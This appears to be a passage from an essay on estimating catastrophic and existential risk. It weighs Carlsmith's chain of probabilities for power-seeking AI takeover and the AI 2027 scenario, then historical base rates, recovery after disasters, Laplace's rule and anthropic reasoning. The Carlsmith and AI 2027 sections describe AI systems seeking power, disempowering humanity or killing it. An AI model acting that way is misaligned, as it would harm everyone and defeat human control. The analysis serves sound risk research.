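For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. These come closer to the main question than the earlier experiments, which concern floods, fleas and Canada. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

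In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines about existential risk rated AI's *capability* of causing such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points on the same scale. On a scale from 1 to 10 it was 0.31 points, but that result could be due to chance, given the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which blurred the difference between capability and probability. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that people might be mixing up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The article charts each group's average answers, but its main text gives no estimate of how much the headlines about existential risk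 changed how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was.

Hoes and Gilardi's study gives good evidence only that the headlines raised ratings on a question that mixes what AI could do with what it will do. They describe this more broadly, as an increase in "concerns" about catastrophic risks, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar terms. The higher ratings are weak evidence that reading about extinction makes people judge it more likely. Readers might also have had a good reason to raise their ratings, if they took the headlines as news that knowledgeable people were worried.

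The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, ratings of how much impact present harms would have fell by 0.42 points out of 10, which was just short of significance after correction, but there was no such fall in the third. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. This doesn't fit the idea that extinction, as the more dramatic story, dominates people's view of AI.

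Vivid stories may still influence what experts and governments discuss, and a survey of individuals can't test whether they do. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books on superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may be something else.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

A forecaster can avoid giving a story too much weight by assigning each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for a catastrophe in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the chance of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

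| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
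| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Doubling the estimate doesn't require a large change to any one step. If each of the first five values rises by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46%, for example, the product doubles.

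Carlsmith himself lists the main objections to multiplying a long chain of probabilities. One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate a later one. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest they were hard to control and that the next step was more likely too. A forecaster who forgets this will treat the steps as more independent than they are.

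The resulting error can be large. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance if it is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Each step has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.2⁶ and 0.8⁶, which is about 13%, or roughly eight times as much. Carlsmith's method avoids this error if his conditional probabilities are right, because they already take the earlier steps into account, but he can't be sure he has adjusted them enough.

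People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate. If six steps each deserve 95% but a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, she arrives at 26% instead of 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried to guard against it by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity will be fine. He admits this is a limited check, since he was already used to his six steps.

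The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, researchers might build power-seeking systems out of curiosity, even if nobody had strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his steps. He did not include other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. If his values for the steps are right, his 5% is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from AI.

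Carlsmith's values may also be too high. If all six are 20% higher than they should be, their product is about three times too high. The research on causes and effects gives some reason to worry about this, since each step in his chain helps to explain the next. A shorter argument wouldn't solve the problem because, as Carlsmith points out, it can make it harder to see how many things have to go wrong.

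Carlsmith got a total risk of about 1% when he used low values for every step and about 40% when he used high ones. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about. He also had broader doubts, because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. The calculation is most useful for locating a disagreement. For example, a reader who accepts every value except the fifth, which she puts at 4% instead of 40%, gets a total risk of about 0.5%.

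### A detailed story with two endings

*AI 2027*, which Larsen co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much more detailed story than Carlsmith's. It describes, a few months at a time, how an American AI company automates its own research and how a race with China develops. In late 2027 the story branches into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

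*AI 2027* says that it aims for accuracy and doesn't recommend either ending. It presents its story as a plausible, concrete guess that becomes considerably more uncertain after 2026, and some of its authors expected the main events to come later than 2027. It doesn't claim that all the events in the story will happen, and by the conjunction rule they almost certainly won't. *Conjunction Fallacy* makes the same point about futurists' predictions in general, which become less probable with each added detail. A wrong detail in *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence against the broader claim that AI could soon become dangerous.

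In early 2026 the authors graded the story's predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the things they could measure had run at very roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track. At that pace, the story would divide around the start of 2029. Those grades are respectable for a detailed forecast, and they are a reason to take the authors' other short-term predictions about AI seriously.

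Seeing a story's early events come true is little help in choosing between its bad ending and its better one, because both follow from those events. A reader might give the early events a 10% chance and think that, if they happened, the bad ending would have a 40% chance, the better one 20%, and something else 40%. Overall, she would then give the bad ending a 4% chance and the better one 2%. If every early event came true, those chances would rise to 40% and 20%. She would have good reason to be much more worried, but she would still think the bad ending twice as likely as the better one.

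The endings differ in whether the AI systems acquire dangerous goals, whether anyone notices in time, and whether the people in charge then slow down. A correct prediction about the speed of progress in 2025 doesn't test any of these. A reader who has just finished two vivid endings may also forget the 40% probability she gave to other outcomes, such as progress stalling or several companies keeping one another in check, much as people overlook branches missing from a fault tree.

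## How often large disasters have happened, and what followed

Bryan Caplan recommends that forecasters begin with how often disasters have happened instead of judging the future from stories. Researchers have counted wars, epidemics, economic crises and the ends of states. Fewer have measured what happened next, although recovery separates a setback from a doom outcome.

### Wars

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and 79% ended within two years. The deadliest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths.

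Wars have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which the few largest account for most of the deaths. Clauset compares the sizes of wars to the heights of people in a country where the average height is the same as in America but heights vary as much as war sizes do. About 180 million people there would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If you walked past them in random order, you would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants don't exist.

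Among the larger wars in Clauset's data, the chance that a war kills more than *x* people is proportional to

*x*^(−0.53)

Wars that kill at least 10 million people are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that kill at least 1 million.

It is hard to tell whether the world has become more peaceful. A large war (one with more than about 26,600 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to last until about 2100 before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck. The risk may still have fallen, though Clauset thinks it can't have fallen dramatically. If it hasn't changed, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World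 War happens about once in 161 years, and there is a 43% chance of one in any century.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) used a much longer record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They calculated the average time between conflicts of a given size, first using the recorded deaths and then using the deaths scaled up to today's world population.

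| Deaths, at least | Average gap, recorded deaths | Average gap, scaled deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

Scaling death tolls by world population matters because the world used to have far fewer people. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, counting civilians, or 3.2% of humanity. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million, or 5.4%. The worst case in the data, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19%.

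Clauset objects to scaling war deaths by population to show that violence has declined, because this assumes that wars grow in proportion to population, and there is little evidence that they do. But the share of people killed is more relevant than the number killed to whether humanity could die out.

Old death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion range from 8 to 36 million, and part of the apparent fall in population may only mean that fewer tax officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb checked whether such errors affected their results by repeatedly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts and recalculating, and the tail stayed fat in more than 99% of cases.

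They also warn that the average of past conflicts is too low for predicting future ones, because the largest possible wars are too rare to have appeared in the record. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average is about 18 million deaths, but they estimate the true average at about 37 million. Caplan's base rate for war should therefore be higher than a simple average of past wars suggests.

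### Epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured epidemics by intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and modern treatments ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to know how diseases behave without either.

Epidemics are fat-tailed too. Among the most intense ones, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 5.7 people per thousand each year. Marani and colleagues estimate that the world could expect an epidemic this intense every 91 years at the rate epidemics were breaking out around 1918, and every 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. They consider it plausible that new diseases could emerge three times as often as now, because people are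 changing the habitats of animals that carry them. In that case, the interval would shrink to 127 years.

They also give a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" in a 100-year lifetime. But that figure is for a pandemic about eight times as deadly as COVID-19 had been when they wrote, which is how deadly they thought COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns, quarantine and contact tracing. They expect a pandemic of COVID-19's actual intensity every 59 years, which gives a chance of about 82% in a century.

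### Economic crises

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, counted 152 falls of at least 10% in a country's output per person, across 36 countries, and 95 in consumption per person, across 24. A country had about a 3.5% chance of entering such a crisis in any year, equivalent to one crisis every 29 years. In the average crisis, output or consumption fell by 21–22% over three and a half years.

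Some economic crises were much worse. NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* notes that output per person fell by 29% in the United States from 1929 to 1933, and by 41% in France from 1939 to 1944. Wars and financial crises caused most of the large falls, but disease also contributed. Marketplace (2009) reported a later count of 158 crises, of which the influenza of 1918 to 1920 accounted for 13.

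These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of a society that grows by 2% a year and sometimes loses half its wealth. If a country grows by 2% in ordinary years, has a 3.5% chance of a crisis each year and loses 21.5% in each one, the mean growth in log output is

0.0198 − 0.035 × 0.242 ≈ 0.0113

and output doubles in about 61 years instead of 35. Crises of this size and frequency slow growth a great deal but don't stop it, even if the country never regains any of the lost output.

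### The ends of states

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied how long 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 lasted, with methods medical researchers use to study death. They left out later states partly because many still exist and partly because the researchers think modern states work differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023).

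A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending also rises with age for about two centuries, then levels off. An earlier study of 42 empires found that age made no difference.

If states last 200 years on average, a world of 100 states would lose one every two years. But many of the endings counted were not disasters. In the main source of Scheffer's data, which Kemp describes building in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), an "end" can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that brought a new Chinese dynasty to power, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Kemp and others, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), write that many early states were "grossly unequal and predatory", and that when some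 of them fell, the majority became more prosperous.

Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. These included the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), some of the best-known examples of collapse. The dataset counts many changes of government as endings and omits several real collapses, so its 200-year average shouldn't serve as a base rate for catastrophe.

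A database of past crises gives a better idea of how often a crisis turns into a collapse. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024) compared societies under severe strain and concluded that there is no typical outcome. *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*, Jehn's summary of their work, gives a median crisis length of 22 years. About half of the crises led to some kind of civil war, and only about 5% led to some kind of collapse. The database has fewer than 200 crises, so that 5% is eight or nine cases, and the true share could easily be twice or half as high.

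### How societies recovered

Some recoveries were quick. In a 2002 paper, the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied 66 Japanese cities that American bombers attacked in the Second World War, destroying almost half of their buildings. Within about 15 years, most of the cities had returned to their pre-war rank by size among Japanese cities. Nagasaki was back on its pre-war path of population growth by about 1960, and Hiroshima by about 1975.

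Davis and Weinstein compared cities with one another, so their method would miss a loss that all of Japan shared. The cities could also draw on a surviving countryside and government and, before long, foreign trade. Russia's oil industry had similar advantages when it recovered after the Soviet collapse.

National economies tend to recover less completely. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) uses more than a century of data on 24 countries and estimates that people later regain about half of the consumption they lose in a disaster. An earlier version of the paper put the average fall at about 30%, with the lowest point after six years. A country that regains half of this is still 15% below where it would have been. At 2% growth a year, it needs about eight more years to make up the difference, so even a partial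 recovery usually takes people past their old standard of living within a generation.

The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, shows that a population and its standard of living can recover at very different speeds. In a reconstruction by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues, England had about 4.8 million people in 1348 and 2.6 million three years later. New outbreaks kept the population falling for another century, and it did not return to its 1348 level until the 1600s. But by 1400, output per person was perhaps a third higher than before the plague. Fields, tools and buildings were intact, so survivors had more land each and could demand higher wages.

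The historian Stuart Borsch argues that Egypt's irrigation system, by contrast, needed constant labour and decayed when the plague killed so many of the people who maintained it. A disaster that kills half the population may therefore make the survivors richer or poorer, depending on how many people it takes to keep essential systems running. Modern economies rely on power grids and long supply chains, so they are probably more like Egypt than England in this respect.

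Archaeologists have also looked for recoveries among people who left no written records. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Philip Riris and colleagues examined population declines over 30,000 years. They used more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates, on the principle that a period with more people leaves more remains to date. Populations that had suffered frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more easily. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups but were more resilient. Bournemouth University (2024) reports that the median disturbance lasted 98 years, and many lasted for centuries.

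Societies that have been through many downturns may be more resilient partly because a population has to survive its first few downturns to have many of them. Fragile groups would drop out early, and the groups left to experience many disturbances would be those that were resilient from the start. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that hardship makes societies stronger.

The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States are an exception to the pattern. They went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and according to the article that Resilience quotes, each recovery was slower than the one before. Scheffer and his colleagues regard slower recovery as a sign that a society is losing resilience.

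Other societies took many centuries to recover or never did. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks stopped writing for about 400 years. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in AD 100, probably fewer than 50,000 in the early Middle Ages, and a million again only in the 1930s. Several other cities had outgrown ancient Rome long before then, so humanity had regained what Rome had lost. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, was once the largest settlement north of Mexico. Seshat, the historical databank behind Hoyer's study, classifies its abandonment between 1200 and 1250 as a collapse, and nobody rebuilt it.

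### Two centuries of improvement

These counts leave out improvements, which rarely happen on a particular day. The figures below are approximate and come mainly from long-run series compiled by Our World in Data, a non-profit research publication.

| Worldwide | Around 1800 | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 29 years | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before the age of five | 43% | 3.7% (2023) |
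| Output per person, in 2011 dollars | $1,200 (1820) | $17,000 (2022) |

The early figures are reconstructed from patchy, mostly European records, but no plausible error could account for changes this large. The changes happened over a period that included both world wars, the 1918 influenza and most of the economic crises Barro and Ursúa identified. World population was higher in 1950 than in 1939, despite the 73 million deaths in the Second World War. Global life expectancy fell by more than a year and a half during the COVID-19 pandemic but had passed its pre-pandemic level by 2023.

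A gradual improvement can prevent more deaths than an enormous disaster causes. About 130 million children are born each year. If 43% of them died before the age of five, as in 1800, instead of 3.7%, about 51 million more children would die each year. At that rate, the improvement in child survival prevents as many deaths in about 17 months as the Second World War caused in six years. The comparison is rough, since a world with such high child mortality would have a different number of births.

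The record therefore supports only part of the claim that destruction is easier than creation. Destruction is much faster. For example, a bombing raid can ruin in a night what a city took centuries to build. But over the last two centuries, people have built far more than disasters have destroyed. Someone in 1800 who hoped for a much better world would have been right, at least about health and wealth. No known disaster has doomed all of humanity.

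### Where the count starts and who is in it

That conclusion depends heavily on starting in 1800. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, or sixty periods of 200 years, and only the most recent period brought gains on this scale. In most of the others, the evidence suggests that life expectancy stayed around 30 and ordinary incomes hardly grew. A forecaster who counts only the last period will regard a much better future as normal, but one who counts all sixty will expect such gains in about one period in sixty, unless she has reason to believe that something changed for good around 1800.

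There is a reasonable case for treating the last 200 years as a new era. People still use science, vaccination and sanitation, and add to them every year. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and since its eradication by 1980 it has killed nobody except through accidents with laboratory stocks. But the same period produced nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who treats it as a new era has to expect new kinds of disaster as well as new kinds of progress.

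Over shorter periods, the choice of start and end dates can lead to almost any conclusion. England's population fell by more than half between 1340 and 1450. France's economy was in ruins in 1944, but by 1969 the country was far richer than it had been in 1939.

How often large disasters have happened also depends on whose history one counts. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the Americas had about 60 million inhabitants in 1492, and that the Indigenous population had fallen by roughly 90% by 1600, after European diseases, war, enslavement and famine. Estimates of the original population vary widely, but few historians doubt that the loss was catastrophic. By Koch's figures, the loss was about a tenth of the world's population, a larger share than in either world war.

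The datasets on disasters largely miss this event. Most of it happened before 1600, when Marani and colleagues begin their count. Clauset's data cover only wars between recognised states from 1823 onwards, so they leave out wars of conquest against peoples whom European governments did not recognise as states. Cirillo and Taleb admit they have almost no information about conflicts in the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived. A list of the ends of states would count the fall of the Inca Empire once, the same as a palace coup.

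Some societies never recovered. The last known member of the Beothuk, who lived in Newfoundland, died in 1829, so the Beothuk did not benefit from the later rise in world life expectancy. Many other Indigenous nations survived and have grown again, though often after losing most of their land and sometimes their language. World averages don't show these losses, because an average can rise even when some societies are destroyed.

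These cases are also the closest thing in history to an irrecoverable catastrophe. They show that one group can permanently destroy another when it has better weapons or carries diseases the other has no resistance to. People who worry about AI sometimes compare humanity's position to that of the conquered. The comparison helps show what a permanent loss would be like, but not how likely one is, because it assumes that a more powerful opponent already exists and wants what humanity has.

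### What the record cannot show

No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than about 19% of humanity, and every country in Barro and Ursúa's data still functioned after its economic crises. Estimating the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe from such records requires extending the pattern far beyond the largest recorded event. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues did this and estimated that pandemics that kill most of the world's population would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. The published article omits that estimate, which depends on the pattern holding for an epidemic many times worse than the 1918 influenza. Nobody knows whether it does. People might isolate themselves as deaths mounted, which would slow the disease, or hospitals and food supplies might fail, which would increase the death toll.

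The recoveries are also a poor guide to a disaster of that size. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and medieval England had neighbours and trading partners who had kept the same skills. After a worldwide disaster, there would be nobody outside it to help. The prehistoric populations in Riris's study are a closer comparison, since many had little contact with distant groups, but they needed far less to live on than people in a modern city do.

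Geographic isolation also used to protect people from distant wars. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East could now draw in the whole world. Nuclear weapons existed for only about the last 70 of the 2,000 years in their record.

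## What past frequencies can say about something that has never happened

Humanity has never died out, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Bryan Caplan thinks they can still learn a good deal from humanity's survival. In a 2016 Econlib essay, he lists forces that have improved life "so far", including industrialisation, population growth, computers and nuclear physics. He recommends three steps for judging how likely each is to end in ruin.

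The forecaster starts with how rarely disasters happen. Caplan argues that if most fears came true, people would be back in the Stone Age or extinct, and that they can't have been lucky "a million times in a row". Next, the forecaster asks how long things have gone well, and gives heavy weight to centuries of success. Finally, she asks how long people have been predicting disaster from this source. Caplan would take a fear of industry more seriously if it were ten years old than if it went back to 1750, because an old fear shows how readily people become alarmed about the subject.

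Alarm can persist without good reason. One of Caplan's readers quotes Adam Smith's complaint that hardly five years went by without a book or pamphlet claiming to prove that England was in decline, during a century in which it had grown richer. But a history of false alarms only makes the next alarm uninformative; it doesn't rule out the danger. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the household should ignore it and assume the ordinary risk of fire, not conclude that the house can't burn. An old fear may also have come too early. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. Caplan's third step counts this warning against today's fears about AI, although nobody in 1863 could have built the machines Butler had in mind.

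### Eighty-one years of luck

Caplan's readers also objected to the million lucky escapes. One pointed out that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity ten generations ago, so nearly all of those escapes required no luck. In their research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) likewise note that some of the most destructive technologies are recent. If the count starts with the first atomic bombs in 1945, the record of survival covers 81 years.

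Eighty-one years is too short a period to show that the risk is low. If the chance of extinction had been 1% in each of those years, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving them all (0.99⁸¹). Yet a 1% yearly risk means a 63% chance of extinction over a century. The 81 years are strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 3.6%, which would have left humanity less than a 5% chance of surviving the period.

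The same reader compared Caplan to a trader who beats the market for 20 quarters in a row and credits his own skill. A trader who guesses has about a one in a million chance of such a run, but among a million who guess, about one will manage it, and he is the one we will hear about. Similarly, perhaps many planets have had civilisations and most of them destroyed themselves, but we would know only about our own.

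A third reply is that trends can break. Another reader wrote that industry, population and computing have all grown exponentially, and that the past gives little guidance on how such growth will end. It can end without disaster. World population stopped growing exponentially about half a century before Caplan's essay, without the worldwide famine many people had feared. The break around 1800 was an improvement, and a forecaster who relied on earlier centuries would have missed it. Relying on the past can therefore make people underestimate the chance of a good future as well as the chance of catastrophe.

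### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula, the *rule of succession*, that gives a probability even to events that have never happened. If an event has occurred in *S* out of *T* trials, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is

(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2)

The formula follows from assuming, before the first trial, that every value of the chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This assumption has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

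Suppose each year is a trial and extinction has not happened in *T* years. The chance of getting through the next year is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2), the chance of getting through the year after that is (*T* + 2)/(*T* + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of extinction within the next *t* years comes out as

*t* / (*T* + *t* + 1)

For the 81 years since 1945 and the coming century, this is 100/182, or about 55%. For the 300,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed, it is 100/300,101, or about 0.03%.

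| Start of the count | Years without extinction | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 95% |
| First atomic bombs | 81 | 55% |
| Beginnings of farming | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.03% |

The figure for 1945 is more than 1,600 times the figure for *Homo sapiens*. Both come from the same rule applied to zero extinctions, so the difference is due entirely to the choice of reference class. Starting in 1945 discards all the evidence from human survival before then, but using the species' whole history assumes that the present is as safe as the Stone Age.

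The rule doesn't help compare the chances of catastrophe and a good future either. Nobody has abolished poverty in the last 81 years, so the rule also gives a 55% chance that people will abolish it in the next century, and the same chance that aliens will visit for the first time.

Even the length of a trial can change the answer. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil drop the 1 from the formula and use *t*/(*T* + *t*), which gives 50% whatever the unit of time. The estimate for extinction based on the years since 1945 barely changes, because 100/181 is still about 55%.

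A more serious problem is the rule's starting assumption, which, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. Anyone applying the rule in 1945, with each year as a trial, would have given humanity an even chance of dying out within a year and a 1 in 82 chance of lasting until now. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

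One can start from a lower chance instead. If *f* is the chance of extinction in the first year, the formula becomes

*t* / (*T* + *t* + 1/*f* − 1)

With a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, the estimate for the next century is 8.5%, and with 1 in 10,000 it is just under 1%. The estimate depends mostly on the starting chance the forecaster chose, and the 81 years of survival hardly change it. With a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, the estimate for a century would have been 9.1% in 1945, before there was any record.

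Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discusses variants of Laplace's rule that allow for an event never happening, and considers their predictions closer to common sense. Suppose you start by giving "never" a 50% chance and apply Laplace's rule to the other 50%. After 81 safe years, "never" has a chance of 82/83, and the risk for the next century is about 0.7%, compared with 55% under Laplace's rule alone. That starting assumption may suit a question such as whether the sun will fail to rise, but it is harder to defend for extinction, which has happened to more than 99% of all species.

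The *doomsday argument* applies similar arithmetic to people instead of years. If you think of yourself as a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the first 1%, so future births are unlikely to outnumber past ones by a hundred to one. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, assumes that about 100 billion people have been born and that 140 million more are born each year, and estimates a 13% chance that humanity will die out by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. The usual objection is that you were more likely to exist if humanity has a long and populous future, which would cancel the argument. Simpson believes his version avoids this objection. He also rejects counting only the people born since the invention of nuclear weapons, because people in any era could make the end seem near by counting from a recent landmark.

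### How often nature could have ended humanity

For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the long class is the better choice, since people have always faced them. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to set an upper limit on the risk without estimating the risk itself. The paper assumes a constant yearly risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the paper treats any higher risk as practically ruled out. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk is possible but unlikely. The whole genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

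They checked these ceilings against other evidence. The ceilings fit the highest extinction rate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, and the typical lifespan of an early human species, between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Most supervolcanic eruptions probably don't threaten humanity, so the ceilings are also compatible with a recent estimate that a very large one happens every 17,000 years. People in South Africa seem to have thrived through the worst eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

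The ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Nobody in the Stone Age could start a nuclear war or build an AI system, so 200,000 years of survival are no evidence about either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how much larger the newer risks might be. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of the natural ceilings. Both numbers are guesses, but the comparison doesn't require them to be very accurate.

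People can also make natural dangers worse, for example by carrying a disease around the world in a day. Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, cautions that the ceiling of 0.01% a century for natural extinction does not account for how fragile modern civilisation may be. Toby Ord, who helped calculate that ceiling, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at about one in six, which is over a thousand times higher. Almost all of the difference comes from his judgment about new technologies, and he offers the one-in-six figure only as the right order of magnitude.

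### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Even for natural dangers, the record may be misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a *survivorship effect* makes the deadliest disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody would be left to count a disaster that killed everyone.

Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a species that might one day develop science. Half of them have a gigantic eruption, and only one in ten of the affected species survives. Scientists later appear on the 500 planets without an eruption and on 50 of the others. Only 50 of these 550 planets, about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. Scientists who estimated the danger from this record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no scientists would find one in their planet's past, however common such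 eruptions were.

The effect matters most for dangers whose frequency scientists know mainly from traces on Earth. It matters less for asteroids, because astronomers can count those now in orbit instead of relying on old craters.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the survivorship effect could undermine their ceilings. Suppose species like ours die out after 1,000 years on average but need a million years on average to develop science. The very few that succeed must do so unusually quickly, so their scientists look back on a history of only about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000. In this model the effect raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, however slowly science develops. It becomes severe only if science is almost impossible before a species reaches a certain age, such as 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible,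 partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia.

A more basic objection is that survival is itself evidence of safety. If we add 1,000 planets where eruptions never happen to the 1,000 dangerous ones, a scientist who finds no eruption in her planet's past could be on any of the 1,000 safe planets or on one of 500 dangerous ones. The chance that hers is safe is therefore two in three. The bias disappears because fewer of the dangerous planets have scientists. Someone who had never heard of the survivorship effect would get the same answer, because a quiet past is certain on a safe planet and has a 50% chance on a dangerous one.

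She gets a different answer if she takes her own existence for granted and asks only what scientists on each kind of planet would see. On dangerous planets, 500 out of 550 scientists also see a quiet past, so a quiet past is almost no evidence that her planet is safe, and the chance that it is safe is only 52%. The dispute is largely over which of these calculations is right. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the survivorship effect after analysing a similar model of supervolcanoes, while *A Pin and a Balloon* defends it and denies that counting one's own existence as evidence cancels it out. The first calculation seems better, because a man who has pulled the trigger of a revolver twenty times and is still alive has good reason to think it isn't loaded, even though he wouldn't have been alive to notice if it had fired.

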